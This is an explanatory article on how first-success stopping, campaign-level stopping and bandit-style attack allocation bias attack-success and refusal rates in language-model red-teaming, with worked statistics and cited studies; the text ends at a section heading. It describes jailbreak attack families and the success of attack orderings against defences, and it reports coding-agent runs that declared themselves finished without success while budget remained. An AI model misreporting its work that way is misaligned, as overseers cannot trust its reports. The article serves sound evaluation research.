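# How adaptive stopping and attack allocation distort refusal-rate statistics in red-team campaigns

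## How a red-team campaign turns attacks into a refusal rate

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately attacking it to learn where it fails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the system's developers. Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and much of red-teaming consists of trying to get that help anyway.

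Red-team campaigns produce examples of attacks that worked. Many also produce a percentage, either the share of attacks that succeeded or the share that the model refused. People use this percentage to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard has helped. In the Microsoft paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence often fails to support such comparisons. Part of the problem is that testers seldom make the same number of attempts on every request. They choose what to attempt based on earlier results, and those choices can change the percentage even if the model stays the same.

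Red-team campaigns vary widely in method, length and stopping rule. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some gave testers thirty minutes and others two weeks. Some fixed the number of queries in advance, while others ran until they met a convergence criterion.

### The parts of a campaign

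An *objective* is one harmful request that the testers try to get the model to fulfil. An *attempt* is one attack input for one objective, together with the model's response. An *attack family* is a general method of producing attempts. For example, repeated random variation keeps changing the wording of a request, while multi-turn search steers a conversation step by step towards the objective. A *grader*, which can be a person or a program, decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker.

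The *cap* is the maximum number of attempts that testers allow on one objective. The *budget* is the total number of attempts, or amount of money or time, that they can use for the whole campaign. Some papers use "budget" to mean the cap.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a red-team campaign run as a public competition in March and April 2025. The organisers wrote 44 simulated deployments of AI agents, each with an objective (an adversarial goal) and detailed success criteria. Contestants attacked anonymised agents, received feedback in real time and refined their attacks in response.

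### One log, three success rates

Suppose testers work on three objectives, making up to ten attempts at each and moving on as soon as one succeeds. They achieve objective A on the first attempt and objective B on the fourth, but fail all ten attempts at objective C. The log contains fifteen attempts and two successes, which can be used to calculate at least three figures that someone could call the attack success rate (ASR).

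| Rate | Calculation | Success rate | Resistance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 2 successes in 15 attempts | 13% | 87% |
| First-attempt rate (ASR@1) | 1 of 3 objectives | 33% | 67% |
| Success within ten attempts (ASR@10) | 2 of 3 objectives | 67% | 33% |

The pooled rate is a share of attempts, while the other two rates are shares of objectives and differ in how many attempts each objective may receive. A resistance rate is one minus a success rate, so it depends on how success rate was defined. From this log, one evaluator could truthfully report that the model resisted 67% of the time, and another that attackers succeeded 67% of the time.

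The name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks. In published work, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it usually means a share of objectives. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version for n objectives and a cap of K:

ASR@K = (number of objectives i with a success at some attempt t ≤ Kᵢ) / n

Here Kᵢ is the number of attempts that objective i actually received, which may be smaller than K. Stopping after one attempt on A doesn't change this figure, because A already counts as broken within ten attempts. It does affect the pooled rate, whose denominator is 1 + 4 + 10, where the first two numbers depend on when an attack succeeded. If the testers had made ten attempts on every objective, the denominator would have been 30, and we can't tell from the log what the numerator would have been.

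Objective C did not break in ten attempts, so we know only that it needs more than ten, if it can be broken at all. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. C still counts as a failure for ASR@10 because the testers made all ten attempts. If they had given up on C after three, its ASR@10 result would be unknown.

### What a rate is an estimate of

All three percentages describe the log correctly, but readers want a percentage that describes the model. In statistics, the *target quantity*, or *estimand*, is the number testers want to know about the model, such as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request succeeds on a single attempt. An *estimator* is a rule for turning a log into a guess at that number, such as dividing successes by attempts.

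If testers ran the whole campaign a thousand times on an unchanged model, following the same rules, their estimates would vary by chance. The estimator's *bias* is the difference between the average of those estimates and the target quantity. If the estimates average 20% and the target quantity is 15%, the bias is 5 percentage points. Testing more objectives reduces the variation but not necessarily the bias. Bias also depends on which quantity is being estimated. If A, B and C were a random sample of harmful requests, the share broken within ten attempts would be an unbiased estimate of ASR@10 but a poor estimate of ASR@1.

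Chouldechova and colleagues use these ideas to ask when two success rates permit a comparison. In their framework, three things fix the target quantity:

- The success criteria determine which responses count as harmful. The paper imagines an "oracle" that applies them without error, such as an expert ruling on a company's written policy.
- The distribution of objectives determines which harmful requests are of interest and how much weight each one carries.
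- The attack conditions cover the attacker's information, resources and constraints.

An aggregation rule then combines the results of separate attempts into one result per objective. The score s(R) is 1 when response R meets the success criteria and 0 otherwise. For a single attempt, the quantity to estimate is Pr[s(R₁) = 1]. For K attempts, it is Pr[max(s(R₁), …, s(R_K)) = 1], the probability that at least one of the K responses succeeds. Both probabilities are taken over the random choice of objective and the randomness in the model's responses.

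Two conditions together make a comparison meaningful. The paper calls the first *conceptual coherence*, meaning that the two target quantities must themselves be worth comparing. In its analogy of a clinical trial, a new treatment is not shown to be better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part. Red-teaming studies do make such comparisons. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, a new attack scored 89% against a version of Meta's Llama 2 model and an older attack scored 31%. The new attack drew 392 responses per objective and kept the most promising one, while the older attack drew a single final response. If each response has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 responses is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore cannot show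 which attack is better, and the group's own reruns add to the doubt.

The other condition is *measurement validity*, which means that each reported rate must accurately measure its target. A rate can fail this condition if the campaign's objectives do not represent the intended distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and clearly be allowed for two.

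Graders introduce errors as well. If α is the true success probability for single attempts, the expected success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The paper gives an example with two models that both have α = 50% and a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The expected rates still come out at 60% and 46%. Those figures imply that the grader recognises 90% of real successes on one model and 76% on the other, with false alarms on 30% and 16% of failures. Equal accuracy conceals the difference, and a reader would conclude that one model is safer.

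Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the method of attack, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as well as on the model. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same. The order of attacks also matters. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) ran a fixed library of 30 attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in different orders. With one defence in place, the first-attempt success rate was 19 percentage points higher when a language model chose the order than when attacks were ranked by their past success.

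In adaptive testing, testers react to results, so the number of attempts on each objective and the mix of attack families depend on the model under test rather than being fixed in advance. Two teams can therefore follow the same written rules and still test two models quite differently.

### Why testers adapt

Statisticians call it *optional stopping* when researchers use the results so far to decide when to stop collecting data, and *adaptive allocation* when they use those results to choose which attack or objective gets the next attempt. Red-teamers do both, through four habits that make sense when looking for flaws.

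The most common stopping rule is *first-success stopping*, which the three-objective log used. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* also uses it, trying attacks on each request one at a time until one succeeds or five have failed. Running a whole library of attacks against every request, model and defence uses many tokens and costs a lot of money, and a second success on the same request adds little to a list of weaknesses.

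Testers also drop broken objectives from later rounds. Suppose a random-variation attack has broken objectives A and B. The testers then try multi-turn search only on C, since A and B already need fixing. This saves effort, but it means they test multi-turn search only on the objective that survived the earlier attack. Cost also gives testers a reason to limit their attempts. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing framework from Tencent's Zhuque Lab that includes stop rules, because every exchange with a hosted system costs money and counts against rate limits.

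When an objective is hard, red teamers may make the opposite decision and give up before the cap. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), based on work at Microsoft, gives the reason that a small model may not understand text in an advanced encoding, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste resources. Automated attackers also give up, with less obvious justification. *AgentXploit* (2026) classified 216 runs by the coding agent Codex based on how they ended. Of these, 83 ended in a verified success and only 29 used up their budget. In 92 runs the agent declared itself finished without a success, and 88 of those runs had budget left. The median unused share was 42%. These runs are censored observations with different cut-off points, and counting them as full-length failures would credit the target with resisting attacks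 that never took place.

Finally, testers move their budget towards attacks that work. One of the schedulers in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* does this by Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing trials among uncertain options. It keeps a probability distribution for each attack's success rate, starting from that attack's past record. Before each request, it draws one random value from every distribution and runs the attacks in order from highest draw to lowest. Successes shift an attack's distribution upwards and failures shift it downwards, while attacks that did not run keep their old distributions. Effective attacks tend to move to the front of the queue, so the resulting counts partly reflect the scheduler's ordering. *CART* (2026), which describes another adaptive system, cautions that a category's share of tests shows how the system allocated its budget and does not estimate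 how common that failure is in the world. In its results, the category with the highest failure rate received comparatively few tests.

Prizes reinforce these habits. The 2025 competition awarded $171,800 in prizes for total breaks, quantity, speed and first breaks. A failed attempt earned nothing, so contestants had good reason to focus their attempts where a break looked likely.

### Finding flaws and measuring a rate

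Software engineers faced the same conflict of purposes decades ago. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for defects so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which runs a program on the same statistical mix of inputs it will meet in use and waits for failures. According to the paper, of the two, only operational testing supports a technically defensible estimate of reliability. Debug testing may still be the better way to improve a program, although it can waste effort on failures that users would almost never encounter. The paper's mathematical models include cases that favour each approach.

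Most red-teaming resembles debug testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish it from safety benchmarking. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models on a common dataset, while red teams look for kinds of harm that no dataset yet covers. When a red team finds a prompt that draws a harmful response, it may not know how likely the prompt is to work again. As Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) write in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, "discovery is not prevalence". One verified failure can justify a repair, but a claim about how often failures occur requires a defined population, a method of sampling from it and a denominator. Choosing between two systems requires matched conditions. Finding no failures proves little by itself, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red teams with limited access or resources frequently miss flaws.

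An adaptive campaign can still provide evidence about a model. Kaur calculates how much for a procedure that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the procedure fails to break a model, that failure provides about 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is safe. A clean result on roughly 4,400 fixed prompts provides the same amount when the question is whether the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. If the procedure breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence. The calculation treats the entire campaign, including its stopping and switching, as one trial. It requires knowing how often the campaign breaks each kind of model, and a success rate from a single model provides neither number.

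## What theory shows about stopping at the first success

First-success stopping is the simplest of these habits to analyse because the decision to stop depends on a single event. Suppose every attempt at an objective has the same probability p of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Repeated random variation roughly fits this assumption, but multi-turn search does not, because each message builds on the model's last reply. The idealised case is still useful because the model stays fixed, so any gap between the reported rate and p must come from the stopping rule or from how the rate is calculated.

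### One objective

Suppose testers work on one objective until it breaks on attempt T, and then report one success in T attempts, or 1/T. The probability that T equals t is p(1 − p)^(t−1), the chance of t − 1 failures followed by a success. Averaged over many repetitions, the reported rate is

E[1/T] = Σ (1/t) · p(1 − p)^(t−1) = [p/(1 − p)] · Σ (1 − p)^t / t = −p ln p / (1 − p)

where both sums run over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The last step uses the series Σ x^t/t = −ln(1 − x) with x = 1 − p. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the same result as their opening example of how stopping can bias an average upwards.

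For p = 0.10, the formula gives 0.1 × 2.303 / 0.9, or about 0.256. One run in ten succeeds on the first attempt and has a measured success rate of 100%. Those runs alone contribute 0.10 to the average, which equals the true value. Runs that succeed on the second attempt add 0.09 × 1/2 = 0.045, and runs that succeed later each add a little more.

| True p | Average of 1/T | Overstated by a factor of |
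|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.256 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.047 | 4.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 6.9 |

The relative error is largest for the objectives on which attacks succeed least often. Stopping at the first success also makes the tenfold difference between p = 0.1 and p = 0.01 look like a difference of about 5.5 times. Capping the number of attempts helps little. If testers give up after ten failures and record a zero, the average estimate for p = 0.1 falls only from 0.256 to 0.235.

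The only unbiased estimate of p from a run that ends at its first success is 1 if attempt 1 succeeded and 0 otherwise, which ignores everything the log records after attempt 1. Let g(t) be the estimate that testers report when the first success comes on attempt t. For g to be unbiased, Σ g(t) · p(1 − p)^(t−1) must equal p for every possible p. Dividing by p gives Σ g(t)(1 − p)^(t−1) = 1. This power series in 1 − p equals 1 for every p only if its constant term is 1 and all its other terms are 0, so g(1) = 1 and g(t) = 0 for every later t. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* states this result for the geometric distribution, which is the distribution of T. Averaging this estimate over objectives gives the first-attempt rate, ASR@1.

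Although this estimate is always 0 or 1 on a single objective, it has a lower root-mean-square error than 1/T when p = 0.10 (0.30 against 0.32).

### Waiting for more than one success

Testers who want a good estimate of p for one objective can keep attacking after the first success until they reach a fixed number of successes. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed this kind of rule in 1945. According to the abstract of *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945), he had explained how to use a blood-cell counting chamber by stopping once the count reached a fixed number of cells. Statisticians call the method *inverse sampling* because the number of successes is fixed and the number of trials varies.

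Let r be the required number of successes and T the attempt on which the last of them arrives. The natural estimate r/T is still too high on average. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that (r − 1)/(T − 1) is unbiased for r of at least 2. The proof takes a few lines. The last attempt must be a success, and the other r − 1 successes can fall anywhere among the first T − 1 attempts, so

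Pr(T = t) = C(t − 1, r − 1) · p^r · (1 − p)^(t−r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying C(t − 1, r − 1) by (r − 1)/(t − 1) gives C(t − 2, r − 2). The average of the estimate is then

p · Σ C(t − 2, r − 2) · p^(r−1) · (1 − p)^(t−r)

The terms in the sum are the probabilities that the (r − 1)th success arrives on attempt t − 1. They add up to 1, which leaves p.

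Haldane's inverse sampling rule suits rare events. With a fixed number of trials, as Lengyel explains, the standard error shrinks only with the square root of p, so it can exceed p when p is small. Under Haldane's rule, the standard error is roughly p√((1 − p)/(r − 2)), which stays in proportion to p. Ten successes give a relative error of about 35%, whether the objective breaks once in a hundred attempts or once in ten thousand. But ten successes take 10/p attempts on average, or 1,000 attempts when p = 0.01, and testing would never end for an objective that the attack can't break.

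A usable rule therefore needs a cap, which requires a more general theory. Girshick, Mosteller and Savage supplied it in 1946. Mendo (2010), in *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling*, credits them with introducing and analysing a general class of sequential procedures for the unbiased estimation of p. Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha (2020), in *Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation*, review the theory that followed. The 1946 theory applies to any stopping rule that is certain to end the run eventually. Its estimate of p is the fraction of possible orders of successes and failures that begin with a success, counting only orders that give the observed totals without triggering an earlier stop.

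One plan in the review stops at the third success or the fifth failure, whichever comes first. Suppose a run ends with one success and five failures. The last attempt was a failure, so the success could have come in any of the first five positions. The estimate is the share of these possible orders that begin with the success, which is 1/5. Dividing successes by attempts would give 1/6.

The ratio is unbiased because every order of successes and failures with the same totals has the same probability, p raised to the number of successes times (1 − p) raised to the number of failures. The ratio is therefore the probability that attempt 1 succeeded, given the final totals. Averaging it over all possible totals gives the probability that attempt 1 succeeds, which is p.

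A practical version for red-teamers would stop after r successes or a cap of B attempts, whichever comes first. The same counting estimates the success rate as (r − 1)/(T − 1) if the run reaches r successes on attempt T, and as the plain share of successes if it reaches the cap first. With r = 3 and B = 100, a third success on attempt 21 gives an estimate of 2/20, or 10%, while two successes in 100 attempts give 2%. With r = 1, the rule is ordinary first-success stopping, and the estimate is again the result of attempt 1.

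### Many objectives of equal difficulty

Testers can combine the results from many objectives by averaging the success rates for each objective or by using the pooled rate. For the earlier three-objective log, the average is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3, or 42%, while the pooled rate is 13%.

If every objective has p = 0.10 and testers pursue each one until it breaks, the average of the separate rates settles at 25.6%. Testing more objectives only makes the wrong figure more precise. The pooled rate settles at 10%, because of a result known as Wald's identity, after the statistician Abraham Wald:

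expected number of successes = p × expected number of attempts

Testers decide whether to make attempt t using only the results of attempts 1 to t − 1. Whenever they make it, it succeeds with probability p. Attempt t therefore contributes p × Pr(testers make attempt t) to the expected number of successes, and summing over all t gives the identity. It holds for any stopping rule that uses only past results, provided the expected number of attempts is finite.

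First-success stopping with a cap of B attempts illustrates the identity. An objective breaks with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B. The expected number of attempts is the sum of (1 − p)^(t−1) for t from 1 to B, which is [1 − (1 − p)^B]/p. Dividing the first expression by the second gives exactly p, whatever the cap. As the number of objectives grows, the average successes and average attempts per objective approach these two values, so their ratio is a *consistent* estimator, meaning that it approaches p.

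A consistent estimator can still be biased in a small campaign. Without a cap on attempts, running n objectives to their first success is equivalent to one long run that ends at the nth success. The pooled success rate is then n/T, where T is the total number of attempts, and this estimate is biased upward. For p = 0.10, it averages 25.6% with one objective, 11.0% with ten and about 10.1% with a hundred. Subtracting one from both the successes and the attempts removes the bias.

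The same gap between the two averages appears in an old puzzle about couples who keep having children until they have a boy. Half of all births are boys, but the share of boys in each family averages ln 2, or 69%, which is the value of E[1/T] at p = 0.5. The average of shares is higher because it counts small families as much as large ones, and small families are those in which a boy came early. Landsburg (2010) concludes in *Brain Teaser* that an expected difference of zero between two quantities does not imply an expected ratio of one.

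### Objectives of unequal difficulty

Wald's identity justifies the pooled rate only if all objectives have the same p, and real objectives do not. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated each prompt's single-attempt success probability and found that it varied across prompts. The distribution of these probabilities also changed greatly with the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its responses are. The average was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures.

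When p varies, Wald's identity still holds for each objective separately. Let aᵢ be the expected number of attempts on objective i, which is [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^B]/pᵢ. In a large campaign the pooled rate approaches

Σ aᵢpᵢ / Σ aᵢ

This is an average of the pᵢ, weighted by the number of attempts made on each objective. Hard objectives take many more attempts to break than easy ones, so they dominate the average.

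On a hypothetical model A, half the objectives have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01. On a hypothetical model B, every objective has p = 0.05. Testers stop work on each objective at the first success or after 100 attempts. On model A, an easy objective takes 2 attempts on average. A hard one takes an average of (1 − 0.99^100)/0.01, or 63.4 attempts, and testers succeed on it within the cap 63.4% of the time. For each pair of one easy and one hard objective, testers expect 1.634 successes in 65.4 attempts, so the pooled rate is 2.5%. Hard objectives make up half of the set but receive 97% of the attempts.

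| Cap | A: pooled rate | B: pooled rate | A: success within cap | B: success within cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 5% | 25.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 5% | 54.7% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 5% | 81.7% | 99.4% |

Model A is about five times as easy to break as model B on a single attempt, but the pooled rates at a cap of 100 make model A look twice as hard to break. Reading the pooled rate as the chance that one attack works would therefore reverse the models' ranking.

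The reversal in the last two columns, however, reflects a real difference between the models. An attacker with one attempt does better against A, while an attacker with a hundred does better against B, where attacks on nearly all objectives eventually succeed. The two ASR@N curves cross between attempts 16 and 17, with A at 57.4% and B at 56.0% after 16 attempts, and A at 57.9% and B at 58.2% after 17. Which model is safer therefore depends on how many attempts a real attacker would make.

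The pooled rate's ranking of the two models also depends on the cap. Model A's pooled rate stays above 5% for caps up to 25 and falls below 5% from 26 onwards. For caps from 17 to 25, the pooled rate ranks A as easier to break, while success within the cap ranks B as easier. As the cap grows without limit, A's pooled rate tends to 1.96%, the harmonic mean of 0.5 and 0.01. The same model's pooled rate can therefore range from 25.5% down to about 2%, depending on when testers give up.

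Pooled rates can differ even more between two models with identical first-attempt rates. Suppose every objective on one model has p = 0.25, while on a second model a quarter of the objectives always break and the rest never do. Both have a first-attempt rate of 25%. With a cap of 100 attempts per objective, the pooled rate is 25% for the first model and 0.3% for the second, because testers spend 100 attempts on each objective that cannot break. A change in temperature that altered the spread of p but not its average could move the pooled rate in the same way.

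*PsychoPass* (2026) analyses 7,525 multi-turn attacks on four language models, each with a cap of eight turns. About 70% succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack used all eight. The failures therefore made up about 30% of the attacks but took about 51% of the turns. Success rates ran from 48% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 81% on a small Qwen model, so the more resistant models contributed more turns per attack. Because turns in one conversation depend on each other, the formula for aᵢ does not apply exactly, but a pooled rate per turn would still give extra weight to the conversations that failed.

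### Dropping broken objectives

Stopping at the first success also changes which objectives are still being tested. On model A, 25.5% of objectives break on attempt 1. This removes half of the easy objectives but only 1% of the hard ones, so about a third of the remaining objectives are easy and the success rate on attempt 2 drops to 17.4%. The rate falls to 11.0% on attempt 3 and 4.0% on attempt 5. By attempt 10, hardly any easy objectives remain and the rate is 1.1%. Model B's success rate is 5% on every attempt.

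Model A's rate fell from 25.5% to 1.1% because the remaining objectives were a harder set. Every objective in this example kept its original p, so a tester would be wrong to conclude from the decline that the attack was becoming less effective or that the model was learning to resist it.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes this pattern, well known to demographers, in populations whose highest-risk members leave first. For example, the rate at which released prisoners reoffend declines with time since release. This could happen without any individual becoming less likely to reoffend, if one group had a constant high risk and another a constant low risk. In the paper's illustration, 80% of the initial population has a constant risk of 0.06 per unit of time and the other 20% has a constant risk of 0.01. The observed rate starts at 0.05 and, by the paper's formula, falls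 to about 0.014 after 75 units.

They also show that selection can make the rates of two populations cross. A disadvantaged population may lose its frail members so quickly that its survivors have a lower death rate than those of an advantaged population. The break rates of models A and B cross in the same way. Model A was much easier to break at the start, but from attempt 5 onwards its surviving objectives break less often than B's.

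The effect distorts results most when testers carry the surviving objectives into a new round. Suppose they spend ten attempts on each of model A's objectives with repeated random variation, drop the broken ones and try multi-turn search on the rest. If the two methods are equally effective on every objective, both would have a first-attempt success rate of 25.5% on the full set, but multi-turn search would have a rate of only about 1.1% on the survivors. A report that compared random variation's 25.5% with multi-turn search's 1.1% would make multi-turn search look more than twenty times weaker.

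The same selection can make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose the developer of model A installs a filter that does nothing, and testers then retry only the objectives that earlier attacks failed to achieve. The first-attempt success rate drops from 25.5% to 1.1%, so the filter appears to have stopped nearly all attacks. Running the unfiltered model on the same objectives would also give 1.1%, which would show that the filter had no effect. On model B, where all objectives are equally hard, the rate would be 5% both before and after the filter was installed. The size of the distortion therefore depends on how much the objectives vary in difficulty, which testers seldom know in advance.

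### Stopping a whole campaign on good news

So far the stopping rule has applied to each objective separately. Testers, or the company that pays them, can also stop an entire campaign when the results look good, which for a developer means refusals.

The smallest example has at most two attempts, each with a 0.5 probability of success. If the model refuses the first, the developer stops and reports the result. If the first succeeds, the developer orders one more.

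| Outcome | Probability | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then stop | 1/2 | 0% |
| Success, then refusal | 1/4 | 50% |
| Success, then success | 1/4 | 100% |

The reported ASR averages 0 + 12.5% + 25% = 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%, so the model seems to resist 62.5% of attacks. The reported rate is too low because the developer stops after a refusal but makes another attempt after a success. This happens without anyone altering or hiding a result.

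Wald's identity holds here too. The expected number of successes is 0.75 and the expected number of attempts is 1.5, so pooling many such campaigns would recover the true 50%. A reader who sees a single campaign cannot pool, and the average of single reports is too low. Shin and colleagues give an exact expression for the error:

bias = −Cov(reported rate, number of attempts) / expected number of attempts

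The formula follows from Wald's identity, because the number of successes equals the reported rate times the number of attempts. In the two-attempt example, the covariance is 0.1875, so the bias is −0.1875/1.5 = −0.125, or −12.5 percentage points. The formula also explains the bias of 1/T. Runs with high reported rates are short, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive.

Shin and colleagues recount a 1968 proof by Starr and Woodroofe that if sampling stops when the running average rises above a preset boundary, the final average will be too high in expectation. This holds for any boundary, as long as sampling is sure to end. A developer who tests until the running resistance rate passes some target will therefore overstate resistance on average. Shin and colleagues extend the result to any stopping rule under which a better result can make sampling end sooner but never later.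 They treat the bias from choosing attacks separately, and it can run in the opposite direction.

*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) shows that the average remains too high overall even when sampling also ends at a fixed maximum length. Runs that cross the boundary overstate the true mean, and runs that reach the limit without crossing it understate the true mean. Similarly, *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) reports that clinical trials that stop early because a treatment looks effective tend to overestimate its effect, while trials that continue to the planned end tend to underestimate it. In the two-attempt example, campaigns that stop after one attempt report an ASR of 0%, and those that continue report 75% on average. A reader who knows whether a campaign stopped early can therefore infer which way its figure probably errs.

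The size of the bias depends largely on when the developer first looks at the results. If the first look comes after 100 attempts, and the developer orders another 100 only if more than half succeeded, the reported ASR averages 49.0%. That is an error of one percentage point, compared with 12.5 in the two-attempt version. *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial* (2017) derives formulas for the bias when testers look at a fixed number of planned points, and gives conditions under which ordinary confidence intervals become valid in large samples. Looking only after each large batch therefore does limited harm to the estimate itself. Repeated significance tests are a separate problem, because each test is another chance of a false positive.

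### The rates that survive first-success stopping

First-success stopping does no harm at all to success within b attempts, provided that every objective has the same cap B and b is no larger than B. To see why, imagine that testers had made all B attempts on every objective. Each objective would then have a full row of B results. ASR@b asks only whether the first b entries in the row include a success. First-success stopping deletes the entries after the first success, and three cases cover every possible row:

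- If the first success comes on attempt b or earlier, the shortened row contains it, and the objective counts as broken.
- If the first success comes after attempt b, the shortened row still contains b failures at the start, and the objective counts as unbroken.
- If there is no success in B attempts, nothing is missing from the row.

The shortened log and the full log therefore include the same successful objectives and give the same ASR@b. Stopping early adds no bias and loses no precision, as long as testers calculate ASR@b by this count. This result doesn't require equal p or independent attempts. It holds even if the attacker learns from each refusal, because the attacker would make the same attempts up to the first success whether or not testing stopped there.

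The three-objective log from earlier, which had a common cap of ten attempts, gives an ASR@1 and an ASR@3 of 1/3, and an ASR@b of 2/3 for every b from 4 to 10. It gives no direct value for ASR@11. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* likewise calculates success rates within one, three, and five attempts from a single set of runs capped at five. It also reports the average number of attempts in those runs, counting each failure as five. Dividing the success rate within five attempts by that average gives the pooled rate.

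The common cap is essential because an unbroken objective that testers abandon before attempt b has no ASR@b result. Stopping on one objective must also leave the attempts on other objectives unchanged. A scheduler that learns from earlier attempts can break this condition, because attacks skipped after a success on one objective cannot influence the order of attacks on the next. ASR@b then describes the model under that scheduler with early stopping, which may differ from the result of an exhaustive run.

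Nguyen and colleagues caution that stopping on a grader's verdict can change which responses the model generates. Suppose a grader wrongly marks attempt 3 as a success, so testers stop there, but the objective would really have broken on attempt 7. A stricter grader that later reviews the saved log will find three failures and no attempt 7. Counting that objective as unbroken within ten attempts would understate the true success rate. ASR@b can be computed exactly from the log for the grader that decided when to stop, but computing it for a different grader may require responses that the testers never collected.

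## What theory shows about choosing attacks by their results

The analysis so far assumes that testers use one attack per objective and decide only when to stop. In most campaigns, testers can choose among several attack families, and they give more attempts to the ones that have been working. This adaptive allocation distorts the pooled rate by changing the mix of attacks behind it, and it biases the average success rate recorded for each attack.

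### The mix of attacks

Suppose two models are identical. On both, one attack family succeeds on 20% of attempts and another on 2%. Testers spend 80% of their attempts on the stronger family against the first model, but only 20% against the second. The pooled rates are

First model: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

Second model: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

The first model looks almost three times as easy to break. More attempts in the same proportions would not close the gap, because each figure is an accurate average over a different mix of attacks.

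The mix can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the developer improves the first model until the two families succeed on 15% and 1% of attempts. If 80% of attempts still go to the stronger family, the improved model's pooled rate is 12.2%, more than twice the unimproved model's 5.6%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Two identical models can receive different mixes of attacks even when testers follow the same rule. Suppose testers try each of two attack families ten times, then use the remaining attempts on whichever has succeeded more often. If the families' success rates are 20% and 2%, the stronger one will be tied or behind after those first ten tries in about 16% of campaigns.

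The effect can be large in practice. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, built a system that pairs a harmful request with a tactic and has a language model write the attack. Using the same attacker model, grader and budget of 10,000 trials, they compared random pairing with two versions of a learning algorithm that favours pairings similar to earlier successes.

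| Target model | Random pairing | Cautious learner | Aggressive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Mistral-7B is the easiest model to break in every column. But a reader who compared Llama-3-70B under the aggressive learner (45.0%) with Mistral-7B under random pairing (25.2%) would wrongly conclude that Llama-3-70B is easier to break. Even when both models face the same method, the gap between them depends on which method it is. Mistral-7B's rate is 2.9 times that of Llama-3-70B under random pairing but only 1.3 times under the aggressive learner. The learner also chooses the requests, so the mix of objectives changes along with the mix of tactics. Against all three models, the aggressive learner's successful requests were more alike than those from random pairing.

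The order of attacks can also reverse a ranking of safeguards. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* found the 19-point gap between two orders when it tested a defence called Backtranslation. Attacks succeeded on the first attempt 12% of the time when they were ranked by past success and 31% of the time when a language model chose the order. With another defence, SmoothLLM, the rate was 27% under both orders. Backtranslation therefore looked much better than SmoothLLM under the first order and slightly worse under the second. With no defence, attackers succeeded within five attempts on 77% of requests when they ranked the attacks by past success, and on 19% when they ran them in random order.

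### Multi-armed bandits

Statisticians study adaptive allocation as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. In red-teaming, each machine, or *arm*, is an attack, and a payout is a success. The gambler has to balance *exploration* (trying arms to learn about them) against *exploitation* (playing the arm that looks best).

The *greedy* rule always picks the attack with the highest average result so far. An *ε-greedy* rule does the same, except that with a small probability ε it picks an attack at random. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) rules add a bonus to each attack's average, larger for attacks with fewer attempts, and pick the attack with the highest total. Thompson sampling, described earlier, also chooses attacks by their results. A *contextual* bandit also uses features of the objective, such as its topic.

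All these rules are designed to collect successes, and a rule that does this well can still give poor estimates of how well each attack works.

### Why an attack's average comes out too low

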